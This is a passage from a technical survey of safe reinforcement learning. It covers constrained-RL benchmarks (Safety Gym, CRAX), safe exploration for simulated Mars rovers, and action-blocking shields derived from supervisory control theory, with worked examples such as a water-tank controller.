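| Expected cost is within budget at the end of training | Lagrangian methods | Convergence in theory, tests of the final policy in practice |
| Expected cost is within budget throughout training | CPO | A bound for each update, with an allowance above the budget |
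| No run contains a violation | Exploration only within states certified as safe; shields that block actions | A model of the environment, or assumptions about it |

A limit on expected cost is not a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because no single run can violate it. With a budget averaging 25 unsafe steps per run, a policy may take none in nine runs out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Ray and colleagues mention alternatives focused on bad cases, such as limiting the chance that a run's cost exceeds some amount, or limiting the average cost of the worst few per cent of runs. Stricter methods limit the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

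Setting the budget to zero closes the gap in theory, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. For this reason, *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the budget to zero for ten earlier methods, including CPO and several Lagrangian ones. It still reports a measured probability of safety for each, because a learning algorithm trained to meet a zero budget may not achieve it.

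### What Safety Gym tested

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot moves through a cluttered space. The robot is Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs. It has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. The hazards it has to avoid vary by task and can include marked danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has two difficulty levels with safety constraints, which makes 18 environments. The layout changes at random before every run, so the agent can't memorise a safe path.

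Each run lasts 1,000 steps, and any unsafe step counts as 1 toward the limit, whether the robot clips a vase or hits a gremlin. Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 per run, so a compliant robot may take unsafe steps 2.5% of the time on average. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. A Point robot that used exactly its budget throughout training would therefore have taken 250,000 unsafe steps.

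The paper compares two standard algorithms that ignore costs, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, as multiples of PPO's result.

| Algorithm | Reward at the end | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
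| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably" met the limit by the end of training. CPO, which was supposed to do better, missed it in virtually every environment. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors and inferred that these tasks were harder than those in the 2017 paper. They had also left out the learned estimate of danger that served as CPO's safety margin in most of the earlier experiments, and they tuned all the algorithms by hand. The comparison therefore does not settle which approach is better in general, but it does show that CPO's bound on each update gave little protection in practice.

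During training, the Lagrangian agents took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO. Ray and colleagues argue for reporting this figure because it covers everything the agent did while learning. They also note that algorithms of this type, which have no model and no long-term store of past experience, must keep having unsafe encounters to learn about them.

On Doggo, complying with the limit came with a large loss of reward. PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limit on average but earned no reward, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of PPO's. CPO earned about half of PPO's reward but exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did, even though PPO is trained without the limit.

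Like a don't-disturb constraint, the cost function covers only what its designer lists. In the easier goal-reaching task, it doesn't count knocking over the vase in the room. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained learning merely moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that people can teach a cost function by example, just as they can a reward, and that separating the two makes prohibitions easier to reuse. For example, a robot that learns not to hit people while assembling one product needs the same rule when it assembles the next.

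### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Safety Gym has several successors, including *GUARD* (2023) and the widely used *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the limit of 25 for goal and button tasks. It reports that two earlier methods, PCPO and IPO, earned more reward than its own method but found no policy that stayed within the limit.

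Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) make the broadest recent comparison in *CRAX*. They built eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, simulated them on a graphics processor and trained each agent for 500 million steps, generally with ten repetitions. They call a final policy safe if its average cost per run is below 25.

| Method | How it handles cost | Within the limit (of 24) | Highest reward within the limit (of 24) |
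|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price | 23 | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a price, with damping | 19 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits cost in each policy update | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 14 | 3 |

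PPO-Lagrangian was the most dependable method at the end of training, but it seldom earned the highest reward. P3O often did, and it learned quickly. Tomilin and colleagues also compared four of the methods during training on the easiest level. Among the tasks where at least one of the four exceeded the limit, P3O exceeded it by the most in all but one. In one task, a humanoid had to keep below a speed limit, and P3O's average overshoot during training was larger than the whole budget. PPO-PID and PPO-Lagrangian also went over the limit while learning that task. All three methods ended within it, so a table of final scores does not show how far each went over during training.

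The count of compliant policies is slightly inflated because even PPO stays within the limit in two of the easiest settings, which therefore don't test restraint. With only three runs, the number used for Safety Gym, the uncertainty in a CRAX score was about 40% of its value. On two tasks, the three runs happened to agree, which made the result look more certain than it was.

PPO-Sauté's designers called its underlying method "almost surely safe", and *ProSh* (2025) describes it as usually the only one of five constrained algorithms that was safe during training on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In CRAX, it met the limit in only 6 of 24 settings. The two findings need not conflict, because Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made some inherited tasks harder. Still, the difference makes it risky to rely on the method's name.

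Learning from camera images remains largely unsolved. On five of the eight easiest tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images, not even PPO, which was trained without a limit. On the other three, images made the limit harder to meet.

One response is to stop relying on the learner for safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even approximate filters on an agent's actions can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training, and that filtered agents can match or beat constrained learners on the task.

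### When zero risk means doing nothing

The delivery robot never caused a collision at its slow speed. If one in every thousand slow trips also caused a collision, a budget of zero would rule out both speeds, and the robot would have to stay parked. Tomilin and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which have imperfect sensors and share the road with unpredictable pedestrians. Perfect safety may be unattainable there, so the designer has to reduce the risk instead of forbidding it. They contrast this with controlling a nuclear reactor, which in their view tolerates no error.

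A budget makes the accepted amount of harm explicit, and people can debate a limit of one collision in a thousand trips more easily than a penalty of 6. Researchers can also measure how changing the budget affects reward. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 15, the algorithm lost much more reward than it gained when they raised the limit to 35.

But a budget also permits harm up to its limit. In two CRAX tasks, PPO-Lagrangian used most of its allowance of 25, while SACLag, a related method, settled at 5.4 and 0.4 and earned less reward. If causing harm increases reward, an agent that maximises reward has no reason to stay well below the limit, so the designer should expect roughly as much harm as the budget allows. That may be acceptable for scuffed vases, but for injuries the designer first has to find out whether any policy causes none.

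## Simulated Mars terrain: exploring only where return is possible

A single serious mistake may end a Mars rover's mission, and drivers on Earth can't approve every move. With a signal delay of 16.6 minutes, the Mars Science Laboratory rover could travel about 20 metres before it received new instructions. Two studies therefore tried to make a rover explore safely on its own. Both simulated the rover on terrain from the same region of Mars, using elevation data from the orbiting HiRISE camera. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, required a high probability that the rover could return. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, let the rover enter only places that it had already shown to be safe.

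### Undamaged but stuck

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover can descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°. If every way out of a crater is steeper than 5°, the rover can drive in undamaged but can't get out, so a rule against damage doesn't keep it from getting trapped.

Most exploration algorithms don't keep the agent out of states it can't recover from. They give it a bonus for visiting little-known states, and their proofs assume that the Markov decision process is ergodic, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. Few physical systems are ergodic. A model helicopter that has crashed, for example, can't get back in the air to continue exploring.

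### A high probability of return

The rover doesn't know the terrain exactly, so it works with a belief, a probability distribution over possible terrains. Suppose it leaves its home cell *s*₀ under an outbound policy and someone recalls it at a random time *T*, when it is in cell *S*_T. Moldovan and Abbeel call the outbound policy δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the rover gets from *S*_T to *s*₀) ≥ δ.

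The probability covers the uncertainty about the terrain as well as the random recall time.

The paper gives counter-examples to three simpler definitions of safety. Forbidding a list of unsafe states fails because a safe policy and an unsafe one can pass through the same state and differ only in what they do next. Requiring a way back in every possible terrain also fails, because if it lies to the left in half of them and to the right in the other half, the rover won't know which way to turn.

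Averaging the possible terrains fails too, because it can overstate the chance of return. Suppose a rover must climb a slope to return, and the probability that the slope is climbable is one half. In the average model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to reach the top eventually. The actual slope is either climbable every time or never, so the chance of return is only one half.

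Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof turns a logical formula into a map on which the rover can get home exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They estimate the probability of return on the average terrain, as before, but subtract a penalty for uncertainty. If a move works in a fraction *q* of the possible terrains and otherwise leaves the rover where it is, the penalty is 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is zero for a move that is certain to work or certain to fail, and 0.5 for the doubtful slope. They prove that the resulting estimate never exceeds the true probability of return, so any policy that passes is δ-safe, although some δ-safe policies fail. In their grid experiments, the penalty was twice as large as it needed to be.

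Planning then has two steps:

1. For every cell, find the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home.
2. Find the outbound policy that collects the most exploration bonus while keeping the penalised chance of return at recall at or above δ.

The second step is a constrained Markov decision process, which a linear programme can solve. The rover makes one move, observes its surroundings and plans again. It treats its current cell as home in each new plan, so δ applies to each plan separately, and small risks can add up over a long expedition.

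### Two kilometres of Mars

The test area was 2 km by 1 km, divided into cells 20 metres across, and each simulation ran for 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel judged the rover by how much it reduced the entropy of its height map, a measure of its uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
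| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much. A rover that used the average terrain without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, although it nominally required a 0.98 probability of return. Lowering the required probability, δ, from 0.98 to 0.70 made exploration almost five times as productive but allowed plans with up to a 30% chance of no return. Requiring certain return was not possible on this terrain. These figures come from a single map, but in randomly generated grids the safety constraint also increased the share of the map the rover uncovered.

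### A safe set that grows

Turchetta and colleagues simplify the problem by separating movement from safety. In their model, the rover knows where each move leads but doesn't know the safety measure *r*(*s*), which must be at least *h* in every cell *s* it visits. It can measure *r* only in cells it visits, and with some error. It starts in a set of cells known to be safe and has to estimate *r* elsewhere by assuming that nearby cells have similar values.

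The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Given the measurements so far, it supplies an estimate for every cell and a standard deviation, which is small near measured cells and large far from them. The rover turns these into a confidence interval for each cell, whose lower end is *l*(*s*). If *r* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance *d*, the rover can certify a cell *s* as soon as some cell *s*′ in its current safe set satisfies

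*l*(*s*′) − *L* × *d*(*s*, *s*′) ≥ *h*.

A certified cell joins the safe set only if the rover can reach it from the set in one move and return to the set through certified cells.

For example, a rover explores a row of cells with a threshold of 3 and a value that changes by at most 1 from one cell to the next. It measures 5 in cell 1, with an error of at most 0.5, so the true value there is at least 4.5. The value in cell 2 must then be at least 3.5, so the rover may enter. The value in cell 3 could be as low as 2.5, so the rover may not enter that cell until it has measured cell 2. The table continues the example with invented readings.

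| Measurement (±0.5) | Lowest possible value there | Next cell is at least | Cell after that is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1: 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5, certified | 2.5, not certified |
| Cell 2: 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.3, certified | 2.3, not certified |
| Cell 3: 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.4, not certified | 1.4, not certified |

Cell 2 would stay out of the safe set, despite its value of 3.5, if it lay below a ledge that the rover could descend but not climb and no other certified path led back.

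The rover looks for cells in the safe set where a favourable reading could certify new cells as safe. It picks the one with the greatest uncertainty and drives there by the shortest safe path to measure it. It stops when no such cell remains or when the uncertainty about all of them is small enough.

### The guarantee and a sudden drop

Turchetta and colleagues call this algorithm SafeMDP and prove two things about it. With probability at least 1 − *p*, where the designer chooses *p*, the rover never enters an unsafe cell while exploring. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements, its safe set includes every cell that could be certified from the starting set if the values were known to within a chosen accuracy.

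That can leave out safe cells. Suppose the true values of cells 3 and 4 are 3.9 and 3.2. Even if the rover knew the value of cell 3 exactly, it could only infer that cell 4 is at least 2.9, so it would never go there.

The proof needs these assumptions:

- the starting cells are safe, and the rover can travel between them without leaving the set;
- every move has one known result;
- the designer knows *L*, and also a bound *B* on how irregular *r* is by a mathematical measure called the norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS);
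- measurement errors are bounded and average zero, whatever has happened before.

Now suppose the row contains a cliff, so that the true value of cell 2 is 1. The rover's measurement of cell 1 and its calculation that cell 2 is at least 3.5 are both correct given its assumption, but the assumption is false. The rover drives over the edge before taking the first measurement that would have shown this. If the designer had allowed for drops of 4 per cell, the accident would not have happened, but the rover would never have left cell 1, because cell 2 could have been as low as 0.5. Turchetta and colleagues state that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge, and give a discontinuous safety measure as an example.

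A faulty sensor does similar harm. If it always reads 1 too high, the true value of cell 1 may be only 3.5 and that of cell 2 only 2.5. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because every reading has the same error.

### Eighty per cent of the safe ground

For the Mars test, Turchetta and colleagues divided an area of 120 by 70 metres into one-metre cells. They measured safety by the difference in height between neighbouring cells, so a move could be safe downhill and unsafe uphill. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each version ran for 525 rounds of measurement or until it attempted an unsafe move.

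| What guided the rover | Result |
|---|---|
| Slope, return and the value of new measurements (SafeMDP) | Safely explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Slope and return | Safe, but explored only a small part |
| Slope only | Soon had no safe path to its next target |
| Return only | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

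On this map, checking only for steep slopes or only for a way back was not enough. But the experiment did not use the settings that the theorem requires. The theorem multiplies the standard deviation by √β, where

β = 2*B* + 300 *I*ₜ log³(*t*/*p*)

and *I*ₜ is the most that *t* measurements could reveal about *r*. This makes the intervals very wide. The researchers fixed β at 2 instead, which aims at safety in each round and not over the whole run. By the model's own reckoning, a move that only just passes at this setting has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and useful exploration, and used *L* only to choose where to measure.

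The two studies also set different limits on the slopes the rover can climb. Moldovan and Abbeel used 5°, the steepest slope it can climb without slipping. Turchetta and colleagues started from the rover's maximum of 30° and lowered the limit to 25° to be cautious. If the only way out of a hollow is a 15° slope, the rover can return in Turchetta and colleagues' model but not in Moldovan and Abbeel's, and we can't tell from either proof which model is right.

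### Relaxing the assumptions

The bound *B* has attracted the most criticism, much of it from research on safe Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same kind of confidence interval to tune a machine's settings by trial. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls the need for a known bound "a severe limitation", because engineers currently cannot derive one from what they usually know about a system. Numerical experiments confirmed that an invalid bound leads to significant safety violations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, but an underestimate can still lead to unsafe experiments, and an overestimate can end exploration early. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that safety also depends heavily on the other settings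 of the Gaussian process.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use neither the Gaussian process nor *B*. They estimate each cell's value from a weighted average of nearby measurements and need only *L* and a condition that makes large measurement errors rare. The computation per measurement stays constant, whereas for a Gaussian process it grows with the cube of the number of measurements. On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, their method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without breaking the limit. A method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), which extends safe exploration to collecting rewards, took 10.73 seconds and broke the limit once. The reported numbers of certified cells, 1,979 and 674, are hard to interpret because the grid has only 1,600 cells. Murali, Deka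 and Baumann also reused *L* from an artificial test grid, so the absence of violations doesn't show that the smoothness assumption held on Mars.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) deals with sudden changes. Its method generates many random functions that fit the measurements and uses their highest and lowest values at each point as bounds. The functions may contain jumps, so the bounds can allow for a cliff if the designer's model produces cliffs like the real ones. The method tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 20 trials without a safety violation. However, at the settings used, each trial's guarantee allows a failure probability of up to 0.1, and adding these probabilities over 20 trials leaves no guarantee for all of them together. The experiment also doesn't test the ability to return, because the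 controller can switch from any setting to any other.

Besides steep slopes, Mars has weak ground that can look harmless, and the Spirit rover got stuck in it. In *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments*, Jiang, Qian and Liu (2026) therefore simulate a legged robot that feels how firm the ground is with each step, predicts how much it will slip, and expands its safe set accordingly. The robot reached its goal safely in all three trials in each of two environments, one of which had abrupt changes in the ground. But the researchers set *L* from the true slip values, which a robot on Mars would not have. They advise choosing *L* conservatively in practice and warn that abrupt changes of terrain may need extra precautions.

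Recent papers also relax the assumption that every move has one known result. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for a rover that skids. It counts a cell as safe only if the rover is guaranteed a way back through safe cells despite the skidding. The designer still has to supply the probability of each outcome and a smoothness bound. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) lets the agent learn how its actions change the state, starting from a known safe set. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns this during exploration, but it needs a prior model with a known error bound, because without some such assumption nobody could certify any policy as safe.

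## Shielded learning, 2018: blocking every action that could lead to a forbidden state

A shield is a program that sits between a learning agent and its environment and stops unsafe actions before they take effect. Its designer describes the dangers in advance, whereas Turchetta and colleagues' rover had to find out which cells were safe as it explored. An algorithm then uses the description to work out which actions to block in each situation. This keeps the agent safe even in its first minutes of training, before it has learned anything. Control engineers developed the underlying calculation in the 1980s for systems such as factories and communication networks.

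### Supervisory control

*Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) studies systems that change through separate events, such as a machine starting a job, finishing it or breaking down. A supervisor observes these events and, after each one, can disable some of those that could come next. It cannot force an event to happen, and it cannot disable some events, such as a breakdown. Engineers therefore call the events it can disable controllable and the rest uncontrollable.

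Let *L* be the set of event sequences that the system can produce without a supervisor, and let *K* be the part of *L* that the engineer finds acceptable. Assume that whenever *K* contains a sequence, it also contains every earlier stage of that sequence. Then *K* is controllable if no uncontrollable event *u* can lead out of it:

if *w* ∈ *K* and *wu* ∈ *L*, then *wu* ∈ *K*.

Ramadge and Wonham proved that some supervisor produces exactly the sequences in a non-empty *K* if and only if *K* is controllable. If it isn't, the engineer has to give up part of *K*. Disabling every controllable event would often be formally acceptable, but the factory would then produce nothing, so the supervisor should disable as little as possible. The union of two controllable sets is also controllable, so joining all the controllable subsets of *K* gives the largest one. The least restrictive supervisor allows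 exactly this set. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed how to compute this set by starting from *K* and repeatedly cutting it down until nothing changes.

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, gives the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each animal has its own one-way or two-way doors. The supervisor can close every door except one that the cat uses between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The supervisor has to prevent any state in which they share a room, and also the state with the cat in room 1 and the mouse in room 3, because it can't stop the cat from walking in. The least restrictive supervisor lets either animal leave while both are in their starting rooms. If the cat leaves first, the mouse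 must stay where it is while the cat roams the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the cat must stay, and the mouse can use three of the five rooms.

The theorem assumes that the supervisor sees every event. Wonham, Cai and Rudie explain in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018) that if some events are hidden, joining two acceptable solutions can produce an unacceptable one, and in general there is no least restrictive supervisor. Communication delays can have the same effect. Size is also an obstacle, because although the computing time is polynomial in the number of states, ten machines with five states each have almost ten million joint states. The theory also met with hostility at first, and a reviewer for a leading journal declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

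Computer scientists meanwhile worked on reactive synthesis, which turns a logical specification into a program that meets it whatever the environment does. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) proved that the basic problem of supervisory control reduces to reactive synthesis with the added requirement that the program restrict the system as little as possible.

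### From a requirement to a game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought this approach to reinforcement learning. Bloem and others had proposed shields two years earlier for ordinary reactive programs. The new paper's running example is a hot-water tank whose controller should learn to save energy. The heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows, so the controller has to learn it. But the designer does know the following:

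- The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry.
- Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and none while it is closed.
- Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out.
- After opening or closing the valve, the controller must keep that setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

Alshiekh and colleagues turn such knowledge into a shield in six steps:

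1. Write the safety requirement in linear temporal logic, here in its version for infinite runs, because the tank never reaches a last step. With X for "one second later", half of the valve rule is □((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).
2. Translate the requirement into an automaton that reads the water level and valve setting every second and enters an error state if they violate it.
3. Describe the environment with a second automaton, the abstraction, which specifies how the level can change under each valve setting. It needs no probabilities and can leave out the heater, but it must allow everything the real tank can do.
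4. Combine the two automata into a game between the controller, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses any response the abstraction allows. Each state of the game pairs a state of one automaton with a state of the other. The controller loses if the requirement's automaton enters its error state.
5. Remove the error state. Then remove every state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state, whatever the controller does. Repeat until there is nothing more to remove. The remaining states form the winning region *W*.
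6. In game state *g*, with current observation *l*, allow an action *a* only if the next state δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) is in *W*.

For the 100-litre tank, the game has 602 states.

### A ten-litre tank

The calculation can be done by hand if the tank holds 10 litres and the level changes in whole litres. The safe levels are then 1 to 9. Each second, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 if the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 if it is closed. A state consists of the level, the valve setting and the number of seconds the controller must still wait before changing the setting. That makes 54 states in which the tank has neither overflowed nor run dry.

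The table shows which levels remain after each round of removal.

| Valve | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 2 seconds to wait | 1–9 | 1–7 | 1–5 |
| Open, 1 second to wait | 1–9 | 1–7 | 1–7 |
| Open, free to change | 1–9 | 1–9 | 1–9 |
| Closed, 2 seconds to wait | 1–9 | 2–9 | 3–9 |
| Closed, 1 second to wait | 1–9 | 2–9 | 2–9 |
| Closed, free to change | 1–9 | 1–9 | 1–9 |

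Round 1 removes the states at levels 8 and 9 where the valve has to stay open, because another 2 litres would make the tank overflow. It also removes the states at level 1 where the valve has to stay closed, because the last litre could drain away. Round 2 removes the states that could lead to one of these a second later. With two seconds to wait, these are levels 6 and 7 if the valve is open, since the water could rise to 8 or 9, and level 2 if it is closed, since the water could fall to 1. Round 3 removes nothing, so 45 states remain.

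When the controller is free to change the valve, the shield allows these actions:

| Valve | Level | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | Open it |
| Closed | 2–3 | Either |
| Closed | 4–9 | Keep it closed |
| Open | 1–3 | Keep it open |
| Open | 4–7 | Either |
| Open | 8–9 | Close it |

With 4 litres in the tank, the shield blocks opening the valve even though the tank is less than half full. Three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 10, and the controller could not stop the inflow during that time. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The preconditions compiled from PDDL3 constraints did not block actions that would make a later violation unavoidable.

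By the same reasoning, the shield for the full-size tank blocks opening the valve above 93 litres and closing it below 4. The controller can choose freely at nearly every level in between, so the shield interferes much less than in the small tank.

No shield is possible for a 7-litre tank. If the valve is closed and only 1 litre is left, the controller has to open it, but three seconds of full inflow could then fill the tank. The algorithm removes this state, which makes other states losing, and it continues until no state remains. No controller, learned or written by engineers, can then guarantee the requirement. For cases like this, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues in *Communications of the ACM*, recommends relaxing the requirement if possible. Here, shortening the three-second rule to two seconds would be enough.

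### Offering a list or replacing a choice

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses. Suppose the ten-litre tank contains 5 litres and the valve is closed. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions, which here contains only "keep it closed". A post-posed shield lets the learner choose any action, but keeps the valve closed if the learner chooses to open it. The 2018 version of Alshiekh and colleagues' paper covered only the post-posed shield.

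A list of safe actions lets the learner make the final choice, but the learning algorithm has to accept a different list at every step. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms, including PPO, have versions that can do this. Replacing unsafe actions works with almost any learner, even one that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

However, when the shield replaces an action, it is unclear how the learner should interpret the reward. The learner chose to open the valve, but the reward followed from keeping it closed. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two answers. The designer can attach a penalty to the rejected action, so that the learner finds out it was unsafe without carrying it out. Or the designer can assign the reward that followed to the rejected action, but the learner may then keep choosing it indefinitely and rely on the shield to correct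 it. Neither method guarantees that the final policy will avoid unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Könighofer and colleagues advise assigning the reward to the action the shield carried out, because naive replacement can slow learning.

A learner can also submit a ranked list of actions instead of just one. The shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe action, and picks a different safe action only if every action on the list is unsafe.

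### Two guarantees for any policy

A shielded system never violates its requirement if the game starts in the winning region *W* and the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The proof is an induction like the one for the four rooms. From every state in *W*, at least one action keeps the game in *W* whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only such actions. The game therefore never leaves *W*, and the learner never runs out of allowed actions.

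As in the four rooms, the argument doesn't depend on the policy, so even an untrained network, or one trained to flood the building, can't make the tank overflow. The policy may still waste energy, because the requirement doesn't cover energy use.

A shield could be safe by blocking nearly everything, so Alshiekh and colleagues prove a second property, minimal interference, which is the counterpart of the least restrictive supervisor. For any action the shield blocks, they construct a Markov decision process that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which taking that action leads to a violation with a probability above zero, no matter what the learner does afterwards. Since the designer has not ruled this environment out, every correct shield must block the action.

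The interference is minimal only for the given abstraction. Suppose that people in the real building always draw 1 litre per second from the ten-litre tank. Opening the valve at 4 litres would then raise the level to at most 7 litres within three seconds. The shield still blocks this action, because the abstraction allows for a second in which nobody draws water. A designer who can justify a narrower range for the outflow gets a more permissive shield.

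Shielding also preserves convergence. The environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that is sure to find the best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process will find the best shielded one. For this to hold, the learner must generally be able to observe the shield's state, which in the tank example includes the seconds left to wait, and the rule for replacing unsafe choices must not change over time.

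### Faster learning in four of five tasks

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the full-size tank.

| Task | Safety requirement | Time to compute the shield | Learning with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | No crashes, and at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | Tended to be faster |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | Tended to be faster |
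| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | Faster |
| Submarine in Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | Not reported | Unchanged |
| Water tank | No overflow or dry tank, and three seconds between valve changes | Under 1 s | Much faster |

The shielded car never crashed, whereas the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the tank experiment, learners found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but took significantly less time with one. Alshiekh and colleagues present the learning curves only as plots, so the size of these gains is hard to judge.

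Part of the gain in the grid worlds came from extra information. When the robot picked an unsafe action, the learning algorithm could update its estimates for both that action and the replacement. With a ranking of three actions, it could update up to four estimates from one step. In the smaller grid, a large penalty for unsafe actions, used instead of a shield, didn't speed up learning, and the robot trained that way never reached the highest reward.

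The shield's design also affected which route the robot learned. In the larger grid, only the robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the shortest route. Robots that submitted a single action, or that were penalized for corrections, learned a worse route. They were just as safe, so the safety guarantee does not ensure a good policy.

Könighofer and colleagues found a similar result in a demonstration where a drone had to deliver a package on a grid without hitting buildings or a second drone. They modelled the second drone as if it were trying to cause a collision. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a reward similar to the shielded drone's, but only after many violations. The shielded drone had none and learned in a fraction of the time. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part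 of the task, and the shield prevented those collisions. They caution that a shield can also slow learning, because an agent may generalise better after it has experienced unsafe states.

### The abstraction has to come first

The main objection to shields is that somebody has to describe the dangers before the learner starts, whereas reinforcement learning is attractive because it needs no such description. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge this as their method's main downside, but argue that it is unavoidable if the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, since there is otherwise no way to know which actions are permitted.

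This reply is correct but incomplete. An agent that has never seen an overflow can learn from experience that opening the valve at 95 litres is dangerous only by risking one. Turchetta and colleagues' rover needed prior knowledge for the same reason. The condition about the state also matters, because if a command is always forbidden, the designer can delete it from the list of actions without a model of the environment.

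The required description can also be much smaller than a full model. The car's shield needed information only about which walls were less than 60 pixels away. Seaquest's learner received the whole screen as input, but its shield tracked only depth, oxygen and the number of divers on board. The amount of computation needed to build a shield depends on the abstraction and the requirement, so details that don't affect safety don't increase it.

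But the reply does not show that a correct description is available. An abstraction that includes behaviour the real system cannot produce only makes the shield stricter, while one that leaves out a real possibility makes it unsafe. Suppose a worn valve in the ten-litre tank sometimes lets in 3 litres per second. The shield still requires the controller to open the valve at 1 litre, and three seconds later the tank may hold 10 litres. If the designer includes the faster inflow in the abstraction, the algorithm removes every state and reports that no shield exists, so the designer learns about the problem before the tank is in use.

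If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, as the worn valve does, the formal game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", where the controller has won for good. This is reasonable for the proof, which covers only environments that fit the abstraction, but the water still spills. Reaching a paradise state shows that the abstraction is wrong, so a designer could use it to trigger an alarm, though the alarm might come too late.

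The tests give little evidence of how often this would happen. Both grid worlds used exact abstractions, and Seaquest's shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator, whereas a shield on a real submarine would depend on a gauge. Könighofer and colleagues similarly point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

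### Where the method stood in 2025

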